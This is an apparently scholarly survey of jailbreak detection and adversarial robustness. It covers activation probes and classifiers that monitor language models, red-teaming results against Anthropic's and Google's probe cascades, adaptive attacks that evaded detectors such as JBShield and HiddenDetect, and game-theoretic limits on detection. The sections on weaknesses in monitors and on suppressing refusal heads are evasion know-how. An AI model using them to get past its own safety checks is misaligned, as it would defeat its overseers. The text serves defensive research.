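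An attacker can change an image's colour values by as little as 1 part in 255, but can only change text by whole tokens. An attacker with the model's weights can still compute gradients, but these only indicate which replacement tokens might help, so the attacker has to test them. The best-known attack of this kind, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a string of tokens to add to a harmful request. Such searches are slow and easily get stuck, so a failed attack is even weaker evidence of robustness than it is for images.

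There is no agreed perturbation budget either. A jailbreak can wrap a request in a story or replace every word of it, so nothing corresponds to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Researchers therefore can't measure robust accuracy, and instead report how often attacks succeed after a certain number of attempts or hours of work. Attackers are still limited, because the model has to understand the request and give a useful answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much two jailbreaks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each. The model answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under the other, where guessing would average 25%. The loss of accuracy varies a lot between jailbreaks, so attackers can probably find ones that reduce it less.

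An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered, but whether a prompt is harmful depends on what it asks for and which policy applies. Some detectors try to detect harmful requests however people phrase them, and others try to detect signs of jailbreaking. Alarming vocabulary is a poor guide to either. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, give the example of a prompt from someone who wants to bake a bomb-shaped cake. They call such prompts pseudo-malicious, and a detector that flags them will annoy many innocent users.

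To estimate how often an attack gets a harmful answer past the detector, Zhang and colleagues multiply the share of attacks that produce harmful answers by the share that go undetected. The product is correct only if the two outcomes are independent. If half of all attacks get a harmful answer and half go undetected, the product is 25%, but the true rate is zero if the undetected half are all prompts too garbled to get a harmful answer.

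### Do jailbreaks leave traces at particular layers?

When nobody is trying to hide them, jailbreak prompts are easy to tell from ordinary ones using activations from almost any layer. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, collected activations from every layer of eight language models and compressed each layer's into 20 numbers per prompt. From the early layers onwards, a simple classifier trained on these numbers reliably separated jailbreaks from benign prompts.

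Three of the eight were base models, which haven't been trained to refuse requests. The result held for them too, so the early signal can't depend on a model having learned what to refuse. Most of the jailbreaks told the model to adopt a persona or ignore its rules, and such prompts probably differ from everyday questions in length and tone as well as in purpose. None of the jailbreaks were produced by an optimiser.

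Kadali and Papalexakis also tried skipping the layers where a prompt looked most like a jailbreak, using a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, and the model still answered 94 of 100 benign prompts properly. They counted incoherent text as a successful defence, and they don't say how many of the 100 jailbreaks would have worked without skipping any layers.

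In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues found a similar early signal in Qwen3-4B, an open model with 36 layers. Probes could hardly separate harmful from benign prompts before the first layer, but separated them well immediately after it. Liu and colleagues trained the probes on 1,000 explicit picture descriptions and 1,000 descriptions of scenes at home. They matched the two sets in structure, but the vocabulary must still have differed a good deal.

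Their tests with reworded prompts are more informative. When they framed a harmful request as fiction at the start of the prompt, probes in the early layers of Qwen3-4B still detected it, but probes in the last layers mostly missed it. In two other models, text added after the request mainly affected probes in the middle layers. No layer's probes caught every kind of rewording.

They also measured drift, as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the activations of the original and reworded prompts, averaged over layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, drift was 0.47 for text added at the end and 0.09 for text added at the start. They interpret the low drift as a sign of stealth and the high drift as disruption. A simpler explanation may be that they read only the last token, which can change when text is added at the end but not when it is added at the start.

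Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, studied individual attention heads, the parallel units within a layer that pass information between tokens. Earlier research had found that a model's tendency to refuse depends largely on one direction in its activations, which researchers estimate by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. Yin and colleagues identified the heads that contribute to this direction. They then compared requests that a model refused with jailbroken versions of the same requests that succeeded. About 10,000 attempts produced only 176 such pairs for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B.

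Some attention heads, mostly in early layers, contributed strongly to refusal on plain harmful requests but became much less active under attack. Others, mostly in the middle layers, responded more strongly to the jailbreak than to the plain request. Suppressing eight of the early heads was enough to make a model comply with over 95% of requests it would normally refuse. A jailbreak can therefore prevent a refusal without erasing the signs of harm that the model has already computed.

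Part of this pattern comes from the method, because Yin and colleagues defined the persistent group as the heads whose response rose under attack. But the definition doesn't require those heads to be in the middle layers. The study only used attacks that targeted the model's answer, so it doesn't show whether the persistent heads would withstand an attacker who targeted them.

Zhang and colleagues report that a jailbreak's nearest neighbours are often plain harmful requests in early layers and increasingly benign prompts in later ones, much as attacked images move towards the wrong class through the layers.

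*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) found the opposite order in Llama-3-8B. Its attacked prompts looked neither harmful nor harmless at layer 18, but closer to harmful by layer 32, the last layer. This is probably because the attack specifically suppressed the refusal signal at layer 18. The two findings are compatible if traces survive mainly at layers that the attack doesn't target. Most jailbreaks target the output, so the evidence remains in the early and middle layers. Once attackers know which layer a detector reads, they can target that layer.

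### What a probe on one layer detects

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested this directly with two linear probes on Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training. One probe read an early layer and the other a middle layer. They set each probe's threshold to block about 1% of a collection of general instructions.

| Test | Early-layer probe | Mid-layer probe |
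|---|---|---|
| AUROC, harmful against benign prompts from one benchmark | 0.643 | 0.933 |
| AUROC, one harmless collection against another | 0.866 | 0.792 |
| Plain harmful prompts blocked | 21 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| Adaptively attacked prompts blocked | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Benign benchmark prompts blocked | 7 of 100 | 26 of 100 |

A probe that detected only harm would score the two harmless collections about equally, giving an AUROC of about 0.5 between them. The early-layer probe separated them better than it separated harmful inputs from harmless ones, so it was largely detecting topic or style. Running the same control in the other studies would show how much of their early-layer separation also comes from topic or style.

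The mid-layer probe detected harm in plain prompts, but its threshold did not carry over to new data. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the threshold to block 1% of general instructions, but the probe blocked 26% of the benchmark's benign prompts. These benign prompts are counterparts of the harmful ones, so they are presumably closer to them in subject than general instructions are.

The adaptive attacker knew the probes' scores and got every prompt past both probes. Keeping the scores secret would hardly have helped on this model. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the mid-layer probe on 800 attacked prompts, and it blocked 30. Only 100 of the 800 came from a search aimed at that probe. The rest came from searches aimed at other safeguards or at the model without safeguards.

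The same kind of probe blocked many more attacked prompts on Llama-2, 48 of 100, but Llama-2 refuses harmful requests more readily and would have refused most of these anyway. The 48 were exactly the requests for which the search had found no version that evaded the probe. In a separate run without any safeguard, the attacker got a harmful answer to only one of them. The block rate therefore greatly overstates the protection the probe added.

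### Sentinel

If each layer misses different prompts, a detector that reads several should miss fewer. Liu and colleagues built Sentinel on this idea. They construct it as follows:

1. Train a small probe on the last token's activations at each layer, and keep the layers whose probes separate harmful from benign prompts well.
2. Run each remaining probe on many kinds of reworded harmful prompt, and record its scores as a list.
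3. Start with the layer whose probe has the highest AUROC, then go through the others in order. Add a layer only if its list of scores is sufficiently different from the list of every layer already chosen.
4. Join the activations of the chosen layers into one vector, and train a single classifier on it.

In an invented example, probe A scores three kinds of rewording 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, probe B scores them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and probe C scores them 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. The cosine similarity between A and B is 0.99, so B adds little and the procedure drops it. The similarity between A and C is 0.70, because C detects the third kind of rewording, which A misses. For Llama-3.1-8B, the procedure selected layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20.

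Sentinel has fewer than 5 million weights and doesn't require running the language model an extra time. It correctly labelled 91% of the prompts in a collection of 5,000 jailbreaks, compared with 72% for JBShield and 67% for HiddenDetect, two earlier detectors that read activations. Since the collection appears to contain only jailbreaks, these figures don't measure false alarms. Sentinel performed quite weakly on a more varied collection of tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.78 depending on the model.

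In the adaptive tests, detection was more robust with several layers than with one. An attacker with full knowledge evaded a single-layer version every time, usually within a few steps, but succeeded at most 58% of the time against the full Sentinel. That 58% figure conflicts with the paper's claim elsewhere that Sentinel keeps over 94% accuracy under such attacks.

Even the 58% may be too low. By the paper's description, the attack was optimised to fool separate probes at every chosen layer, whereas Sentinel uses one classifier on the joined activations. Testers of some image detectors made the same mistake. Liu and colleagues report that the attack made unsteady progress because the layers' gradients conflicted. They treat this as protection, but the optimiser could equally have been failing. They also tried an attack with an additional constraint on the activations. This attack always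 failed, and they concluded that Sentinel makes full-knowledge attacks practically infeasible. But an attacker doesn't have to accept that constraint, and the simpler attack often worked.

Sentinel's selection procedure compares how layers score prompts that were not designed to evade Sentinel. Two layers can score these prompts quite differently and still be easy to fool at once, because the difficulty of fooling both depends on their gradients, as in the linear model of many probes.

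### JBShield and its replacement

JBShield checks a prompt's last-token activations for two concepts, one for toxic content and one for jailbreaking. It scores each concept at a single layer and flags the prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. Its designers had reported that no attacks succeeded in some settings. Derya and Sunar attacked it with full knowledge of how it works and succeeded 53.4% of the time in the strongest of five initial settings, and 64.1% of the time against a recalibrated version. All the attacked prompts had a high jailbreak score, but nearly all had a low toxic score, which was enough to avoid a flag.

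They then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification, which reads three layers and five token positions. For each of layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama-3-8B, they compute a refusal direction r from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. For a new prompt x, the detector calculates

F(x) at layer l, position p = cos(r_l, h_l,p(x))

where h stands for the activations and p runs over the last five tokens. The resulting 15 numbers are the prompt's fingerprint. Derya and Sunar fit one bell-shaped distribution to the fingerprints of harmless prompts and another to those of plain harmful prompts. The detector's score is

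M(x) = min( d₊(x), d₋(x) )

where d₊ and d₋ are the Mahalanobis distances from the fingerprint to the harmless and harmful groups. It flags a prompt if M is above a threshold that about 5% of the calibration prompts exceed.

The detector is designed to flag only prompts that resemble neither ordinary group. A plain harmful request passes because its fingerprint is typical of the harmful group, and the system relies on the language model to refuse it. The 164 prompts that had defeated JBShield fit this description, with a median score of 7.1 compared with 2.7 for both ordinary groups, and the new detector flagged all of them. When Derya and Sunar lowered the false positive rate to 1%, it still flagged 81% of them.

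Jailbreaks that read like ordinary requests are harder to detect. Derya and Sunar tested nine standard attacks with 50 prompts each. Detection was at least 96% for six of them and 88% for GCG, but only 72% for AutoDAN and 58% for PAIR. AutoDAN and PAIR both produce fluent text, PAIR by having a language model rewrite its own attempts. JBShield did better, detecting 97% of AutoDAN prompts and 77% of PAIR prompts, but its designers had given it examples of each kind of attack.

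When Derya and Sunar attacked their own detector with full knowledge of it, the best attack succeeded on 7% of prompts and took about 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. They argue that the attacker's two goals conflict because suppressing refusal moves the fingerprint away from the harmless group, while evading the detector requires moving it closer. The attacker could get the model to comply in 95% of cases, but the detector usually flagged the attempt.

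However, this test seems to contain an error. The printed objective includes a term meant to bring the fingerprint closer to the harmless group, but minimising it would push the fingerprint further away. This may be only a misprint, but in a pilot test on 20 prompts, the attack did best with the smallest weight on that term, as one would expect if the term weakened the attack. If the experiments used the printed formula, the 7% is little evidence of what a competent attacker could do. The detector has also been tested only against token-based attacks on one model.

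### Tracking a prompt's neighbours

Zhang and colleagues' detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, ranks a new prompt's nearest neighbours among a fixed set of benign prompts and records how that ranking changes from layer to layer across the whole network. An outlier detector, trained only on benign prompts, then flags unusual sequences of ranks. On Llama-2-7B, it caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary benign prompts and 2% of pseudo-malicious ones. Zhang and colleagues report that it still caught 85% under an adaptive attack on Vicuna-7B.

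They regard neighbour rankings as hard to optimise against, but that difficulty is also a reason to be cautious about the 85%. A rank stays the same under most small changes to the activations and then jumps, so its gradient is nearly always zero. Changes in which points counted as neighbours also made local intrinsic dimensionality look robust at first.

Zhang and colleagues attacked HiddenDetect, which compares a prompt's activations with a refusal direction at several layers, to show that other detectors are fragile. Its detection rate fell to about 4% on Llama-2 and almost zero on Vicuna. Reading several layers gave HiddenDetect almost no protection, perhaps because it combines them into one simple score that an attacker can lower directly. Derya and Sunar also note that researchers with full access to the model have defeated activation monitors, including ones based on Mahalanobis distance.

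### The all-layer probe in Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues describe an Anthropic system that combines a probe with a separate language model. Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained to judge whether text violates a written set of rules, here about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Attackers got past it by making the prompt and the answer each look harmless when read alone. An exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt, stopped many of these attacks but took 50% more compute to run.

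The probe reuses activations that the protected model computes anyway. At each token t, it joins the activations of all layers into one vector ψ_t and computes a score

z_t = W·ψ_t + b

where training sets the weights W and the constant b. A positive score means that the exchange is more likely harmful than not. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for Gemma 3 27B, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

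A single token can get a high score by accident, so during training the probe averages the scores of the last 16 tokens. If one token scores 20 and the other fifteen score −3 (invented figures), the average is about −1.6 and the exchange still looks harmless. In use, the probe instead keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

The training labels pose another problem, because they apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token by

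w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

where z̄ is the averaged score and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. If the averaged scores at four points are −4, −3, 0 and 3, the last one gets 95% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, training then rewards the probe for recognising the harmful passage and hardly penalises it for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting concentrates the penalty on the worst false alarm. This suits a system in which one flag stops the whole answer.

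Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, in which people had tried to get weapons information out of a model. They excluded exchanges by anyone whose work was in the training data. With thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe on Claude Sonnet 4. The probe beat a small language-model classifier and nearly matched a larger one based on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Removing either the averaging or the weighting made the probe worse.

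Using fewer layers also made the probe perform worse, which supports reading many layers. But a probe on all layers has far more weights than a probe on a few, and these attacks were static, so the comparison doesn't show whether additional layers make evasion harder for an attacker who targets the probe.

The probe and the Haiku classifier tended to make different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than either alone. The final system uses both in a cascade. The probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the classifier, about 5.5% of traffic in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For these exchanges, the system combines the scores as

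z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

and refuses if the result is too high. Google DeepMind developed a similar pairing for Gemini, described by Kramár, Engels and colleagues in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Their probes look for help with cyberattacks rather than weapons information, and their tests included adaptive red-teaming as well as known jailbreaks. They found that very long inputs were a particular difficulty for existing probe designs.

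### How much of the protection comes from the probe?

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking Anthropic's complete system. They looked for a universal jailbreak, one method for getting detailed answers to eight weapons questions. Cunningham and colleagues count a jailbreak as high-risk if it answers more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The table compares the final system with its predecessors and gives each system's compute as a percentage of the oldest one's.

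| System | Computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses much less compute, and the probe accounts for most of the last reduction, from 27.8 to 3.5. The evidence that the probe also makes the system more robust is much weaker. If the final system were as vulnerable as the one before it, red-teamers would have found an average of about 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none about 48% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests. The final system refuses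 slightly more ordinary traffic than either of the two before it.

No red-teamer found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in sufficient detail. No one in the official programme found one for the earlier cascade either, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The red-teaming provides some evidence about the probe itself. If the probe's score stays low, the exchange never reaches the classifier, so an attacker who could reliably fool the probe would face only Claude's own refusals. Human red-teamers apparently found the probe difficult to fool reliably. But they worked by submitting prompts, whereas an attacker with the model's weights could optimise against the probe directly. To isolate the probe's contribution, the same red-teamers would have to attack the model with no safeguard, with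 the probe alone, and with the classifier alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed made this kind of comparison using automated attacks on Vicuna, and the probes contributed almost nothing. Their stack had seven safeguards, including the two probes and a guard model, a separate language model that judges prompts and answers. Attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against the full stack, 3.0% against the guard model alone, and 57.3% against the other six safeguards together. With only the two probes, attacks succeeded 74.7% of the time, about the same as with no safeguards (74%). The full-stack result alone could have made the probes seem useful.

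Those probes are much simpler than Anthropic's, which reads every layer and keeps checking while the model writes its answer. An attacker can phrase a prompt in many ways, but a useful answer has to contain the harmful information in some form, so the answer may be harder to hide from a probe than the prompt.

The guard model's results also varied with the type of attack. When Alotaibi and Ahmed switched to an attacker that uses a language model to rewrite its prompts, the success rate against the guard rose from 3.0% to 19.3%, even though this attacker made about one thirtieth as many attempts. They also could not predict a stack's performance from separate tests of its parts. For the six safeguards without the guard, they counted the requests that got past all of them in separate tests and got an estimate of 47.3%, ten points below the actual rate.

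## Can the contest between attacker and detector end?

Every detector in the re-tests of 2017 to 2021 failed, but that doesn't show that the next one will. A theorem by Tramèr is more general because it covers all detectors, whichever layers they use. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on an opponent's choices, addresses the related question of whether repeated attack and retraining ever settle into a state that neither side can improve on.

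### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr proves that anyone who has a classifier and detector that are together robust at distance ε can use them to build a classifier robust at ε/2. The pair is robust on an image x with label y if it accepts x as y and accepts no image within ε of x under any other label.

The new classifier receives an image x̂, which an attacker may have altered:

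1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier returns the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, x′, and returns the detector's label for x′.
3. If there is no such image, it returns a random label.

Suppose the detector is robust on x, and the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. The original x then lies within ε/2 of x̂, and the detector accepts it, so the search has at least one image to find. It may find a different one, but by the triangle inequality

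d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is within ε of the original, and the detector gives the label y to every image it accepts within that distance. The classifier therefore returns y whichever accepted image it finds. Its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least the detector's at ε.

If the detector is robust at 8/255, the classifier is robust at 4/255. If a colour value is 100 in the original and the attacker raises it to 104, the search covers values from 100 to 108, all within 8 of the original. If the attacker could raise it to 105, the search might reach 109, which is outside the range where the detector is robust.

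The idea comes from error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, but choosing the nearest valid message corrects only one.

A classifier robust at ε/2 also yields a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it. Suppose it accepts an attacked image at distance ε from a clean image x. The point halfway between them must then have the same label as the attacked image. That point is within ε/2 of x, so the label is correct for both. But the detector also rejects clean images near a class boundary, so its accuracy on clean images falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

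### Why a classifier nobody can run is still informative

The search makes the classifier far too slow to use. With a budget of 4/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can be any of nine whole numbers, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ images to search. An optimiser could search faster, but it might miss the accepted images.

Tramèr's method of turning a robust detector into a robust classifier needs no further training or data. A very robust detector would therefore mean that today's training images already suffice for a very robust classifier, given enough computing time for each input. Tramèr doubts that computing time is what limits robust classifiers. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but robust accuracy drops on new images. For one artificial task, other researchers have proved that robustness requires more data regardless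 of computing power.

This is evidence rather than proof. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a robust classifier exists for some artificial tasks but is hard to compute. Tramèr thinks natural images are different because human vision handles them quickly.

### Checking published claims

The reduction lets a reader compare a detector's results with the longer record of robust classifiers. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors, using a lower limit for the accuracy of the whole system:

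robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + error on clean images)

One CIFAR-10 detector had a 20% false positive rate, missed 19% of adaptive attacks with an L2 budget of 4, and used a classifier with 5% clean error. These error rates add up to 44%, which implies a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%. The same detector was also tested on handwritten digits, with perturbations allowed to exceed the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of another class. A good attack should have reduced the detector to guessing in that test.

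For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was more robust than any that existed. The difference was usually large, but for three of the 12 it was at most 7 percentage points. Most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks, but Tramèr treats their results as estimates of worst-case robustness. His survey therefore shows how far such results are from real robustness, but not that every designer claimed to have achieved it.

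His comparison figures date from about 2021, and classifiers have improved since. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. Its robust accuracy can't exceed 93.6% at any budget, or 75.28% at budgets above 8/255. Four of the surveyed results concern L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Detector | Reported accuracy with detection | Budget for the implied classifier | Best classifier around 2021 | Bunzel's most robust model |
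|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC (2019) | at least 96% at 4/255 | 2/255 | 85% | at most 93.6% |
| Class scores under added noise (2019) | at least 66% at 8/255 | 4/255 | 79% | at least 75.28% |
| Mahalanobis scores (2018) | at least 81% at 20/255 | 10/255 | 59% | at most 75.28% |
| Generative classifier (2019) | at least 80% at 26/255 | 13/255 | 44% | at most 75.28% |

Three of the four detectors still imply a classifier better than this one. The exception is the detector that adds noise and monitors the class scores. Its 66% figure looks plausible, but a later attack evaded it completely. The check can therefore expose implausible claims, but a claim that passes may still be false.

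The implied classifier accuracy is also a useful check on recent detectors. RADAR's designers report that at most 6% of attacks succeeded at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, with 5% of clean images flagged. If we assume the classifier mislabels 7% of clean images, the system's robust accuracy is at least 82%. That implies a classifier with 82% robust accuracy at 8/255, well above 75.28%. But their results at smaller budgets suggest that the attacks' true success rate against one detector is at least 17%, which would lower the implied accuracy to 71%.

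Vashagh and Razavi-Far report much weaker results, which are easier to believe. Their verifier flags 5.5% of clean images, 57% of successful attacks at 8/255 get past it, and the classifier mislabels 7% of clean images. The system's robust accuracy is therefore at least 30%, a figure the reduction gives no reason to doubt. However, an adversarially trained classifier that never rejects an input also counts as a detector under Tramèr's definition, and the best one reaches 75% robust accuracy at the same perturbation size.

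### What the reduction doesn't rule out

The reduction still allows a substantial gain from rejecting inputs, because doubling the attack budget can greatly lower a classifier's robust accuracy. The classifier behind Tramèr's 2021 figures had 59% robust accuracy at 10/255 and 44% at 13/255. A detector with 59% at 20/255 would be consistent with the reduction, and would beat the classifier by at least 15 points at that budget, where the classifier's accuracy can be no higher than 44%. Tramèr writes that a detection option doesn't help robustness, "or at least, not much", which understates the possible gain.

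The theorem also doesn't rule out a detector that stops some attacks. It shows that a partially robust detector can be turned into a partially robust classifier, and a system with 30% robust accuracy may still be worth having if the alternative is zero.

Some limits on classifiers also apply to detectors. For certain tasks, researchers have proved that any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy at some budget ε. The same trade-off must hold for detectors at 2ε, because Tramèr's reduction turns a robust detector into a classifier that is robust at half the distance. (His paper prints ε/2 here, but the reduction gives 2ε.) Proofs that robust classifiers are hard to compute don't carry over, because the classifier built by the reduction is itself slow.

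The proof also requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure for adversarial patches, which are blocks of altered pixels such as stickers, doesn't obey it. The proof fits text even less well, because a jailbreak may have no clean original and there is no agreed limit on the size of the change to halve. Whether a similar theorem holds for language-model probes is an open question.

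### Certified detection and the price of rejecting

A certificate is a proof, computed for a particular image, that no perturbation within the budget can produce a wrong output, so a later attack can't overturn it. One common way to compute a certificate is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a unit doubles one input and subtracts another, and each input can vary by 0.1 in either direction, the result can vary by at most 0.3 in either direction. Repeating this at every layer gives an upper and a lower bound on each class's score. If the right class's lower bound exceeds every other class's upper bound, no allowed perturbation can change the label.

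These ranges widen with depth, partly because the method lets every activation take its worst value at once, even when no single image could cause that. Many images therefore get no certificate even though no attack on them would succeed. A detector needs a weaker certificate, which only has to show that no wrong class can outscore both the right class and the "reject" output.

Tramèr compares a certified CIFAR-10 classifier from 2020 with a certified detector that Sheikholeslami and colleagues published in 2021. The classifier has 39% certified accuracy at 4/255, and the detector has 37% at 8/255. At twice those budgets, the classifier has 33% at 8/255 and the detector has 32% at 16/255. The reduction would predict this pattern, although two pairs of numbers are not much evidence. When both are compared at 8/255, rejecting inputs gained four points.

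Even with detection, the certified accuracy is about half of what the best adversarially trained classifier now achieves under strong attacks, and those guarantees hold only for the stated norm. If an operator turned the certified classifier into a detector by rejecting every image without a certificate at 4/255, the system would accept and correctly label only 39% of clean images.

A rejection system without certificates loses much less clean accuracy than a certified one, but its performance against new attacks isn't guaranteed. Its results depend heavily on how many clean images the operator is willing to reject. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier catches 39% of adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 when its thresholds flag 5% of clean images, but only 22% when they flag 1%.

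### Why retraining on the last attack may never settle

Take a defender who can read either shallow or deep activations, and an attacker who can hide the traces at either depth. The figures, which are invented, are the share of attacks that the detector catches:

| | Attack hides shallow traces | Attack hides deep traces |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reads shallow layers | 20% | 90% |
| Detector reads deep layers | 80% | 10% |

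If the detector reads shallow layers, the attacker hides the traces that the attack leaves there. The defender retrains on those attacks, switches to deep layers and catches 80% of them. The attacker then hides the traces in deep layers, the detection rate falls to 10%, and the defender switches back to shallow layers. This cycle never ends, although each round of retraining appears very successful against the previous attack.

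In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove a similar result for classifiers in general. They consider two classes and an attacker who incurs a small penalty, either for each image altered or for how far the image is moved. They show that this contest has no pure Nash equilibrium, so for any classifier and attack that don't use randomness, at least one side can gain by changing only its own choice.

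If there is a penalty for altering images, the attacker only alters those close enough to the class boundary to be pushed across it. In a classifier of cats and dogs, for example, the attack moves all the dogs out of the strip just on the "dog" side of the boundary. Any image still there is a cat, so the defender's best response is to relabel the strip "cat". That moves the boundary, and the old attack is no longer the best one. Without the penalty, the attacker may as well push every image towards the boundary, and a stable but uninteresting state can exist in which the defender cannot counter the attack.

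Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training will never give a perfect defence. That is probably true, but the theorem doesn't show how much damage each new attack does. A game without an equilibrium can still have a best defence, the one with the smallest worst-case loss. In the table, that is reading shallow layers, which always catches at least 20%. For two classes and an attacker without penalties, *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) reports that a classifier with the smallest possible worst-case error always exists. Hardening is meant to find this kind of solution, because it trains against new attacks on the current detector rather than a stock of old ones. But training a neural network isn't guaranteed to find it.

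*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) proves that, under stronger assumptions, alternating updates settle in a game between a generator of harmful prompts and a classifier that tries to catch them. The proof treats each player's choice as a probability distribution, with an objective that is convex for one player and concave for the other. The objective is not convex or concave in a neural network's weights, so the proof doesn't cover ordinary training.

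### The order of moves, and randomised defences

In the invented game, a defender who chooses first catches at most 20% of attacks. If the attacker chooses first, the defender catches at least 80%. A deployed detector is like the defender who chooses first, because its weights are fixed while attackers look for a way past it. Pinot and colleagues similarly conclude that, in their game, an attack meant to work on any classifier is always less effective than one made for a particular classifier.

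Randomising removes this difference. If the defender tosses a fair coin for each input to decide which layers to read, the detector catches 50% of attacks, whichever traces the attacker hides. An attacker who randomly hides shallow traces in four out of seven attacks can keep any defender from catching more than 50%.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves a result for classifiers that holds under quite general conditions. When both sides may randomise, the lowest error the defender can guarantee equals the highest error the attacker can guarantee. For any margin, however small, there is therefore a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain more than that margin by switching. In that sense the contest can end, but the error may still be high, and finding the attacker's best move exactly is usually intractable.

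If the attacker and detector each have a short list of options, an ordinary optimisation method can solve the game between them. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) does this with published attacks and defences. But the solution is valid only for the listed attacks, and the re-tests of detectors succeeded largely by using newly invented attacks.

Randomness is also less valuable than these results suggest. In Meunier and colleagues' example, class A lies at 0 on a line and class B is split equally between −1 and 1. The classes are equally common, and the attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier outputs B only below −½, and the other only above ½. The attacker can make either classifier wrong every time. Choosing between them by coin toss lowers the error to ¾. But a classifier that always outputs A has an error of only ½, because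 it is wrong only on class B. Averaging the two classifiers' scores happens to give this classifier. No defence can do better, because the attacker can move every point to 0.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, prove that this holds generally. For any randomised classifier with two classes, some deterministic classifier does better. Randomising can still help a defender who doesn't have that deterministic classifier available. Averaging classifiers isn't a reliable way to find it. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, give an example in which the average of two classifiers is less robust than either one.

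With three classes, the most robust classifier may need to be random. Suppose an attacker can make an image of any class identical to one of any other class, but no altered image could have come from all three. A deterministic classifier must favour one class for each shared image. At most one class can be favoured over both of the others, so the attacker can succeed on at least two thirds of images. A classifier that tosses a coin between the two possible classes is wrong only half of the time. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* identifies necessary conditions for such a gain and constructs several cases where it is large.

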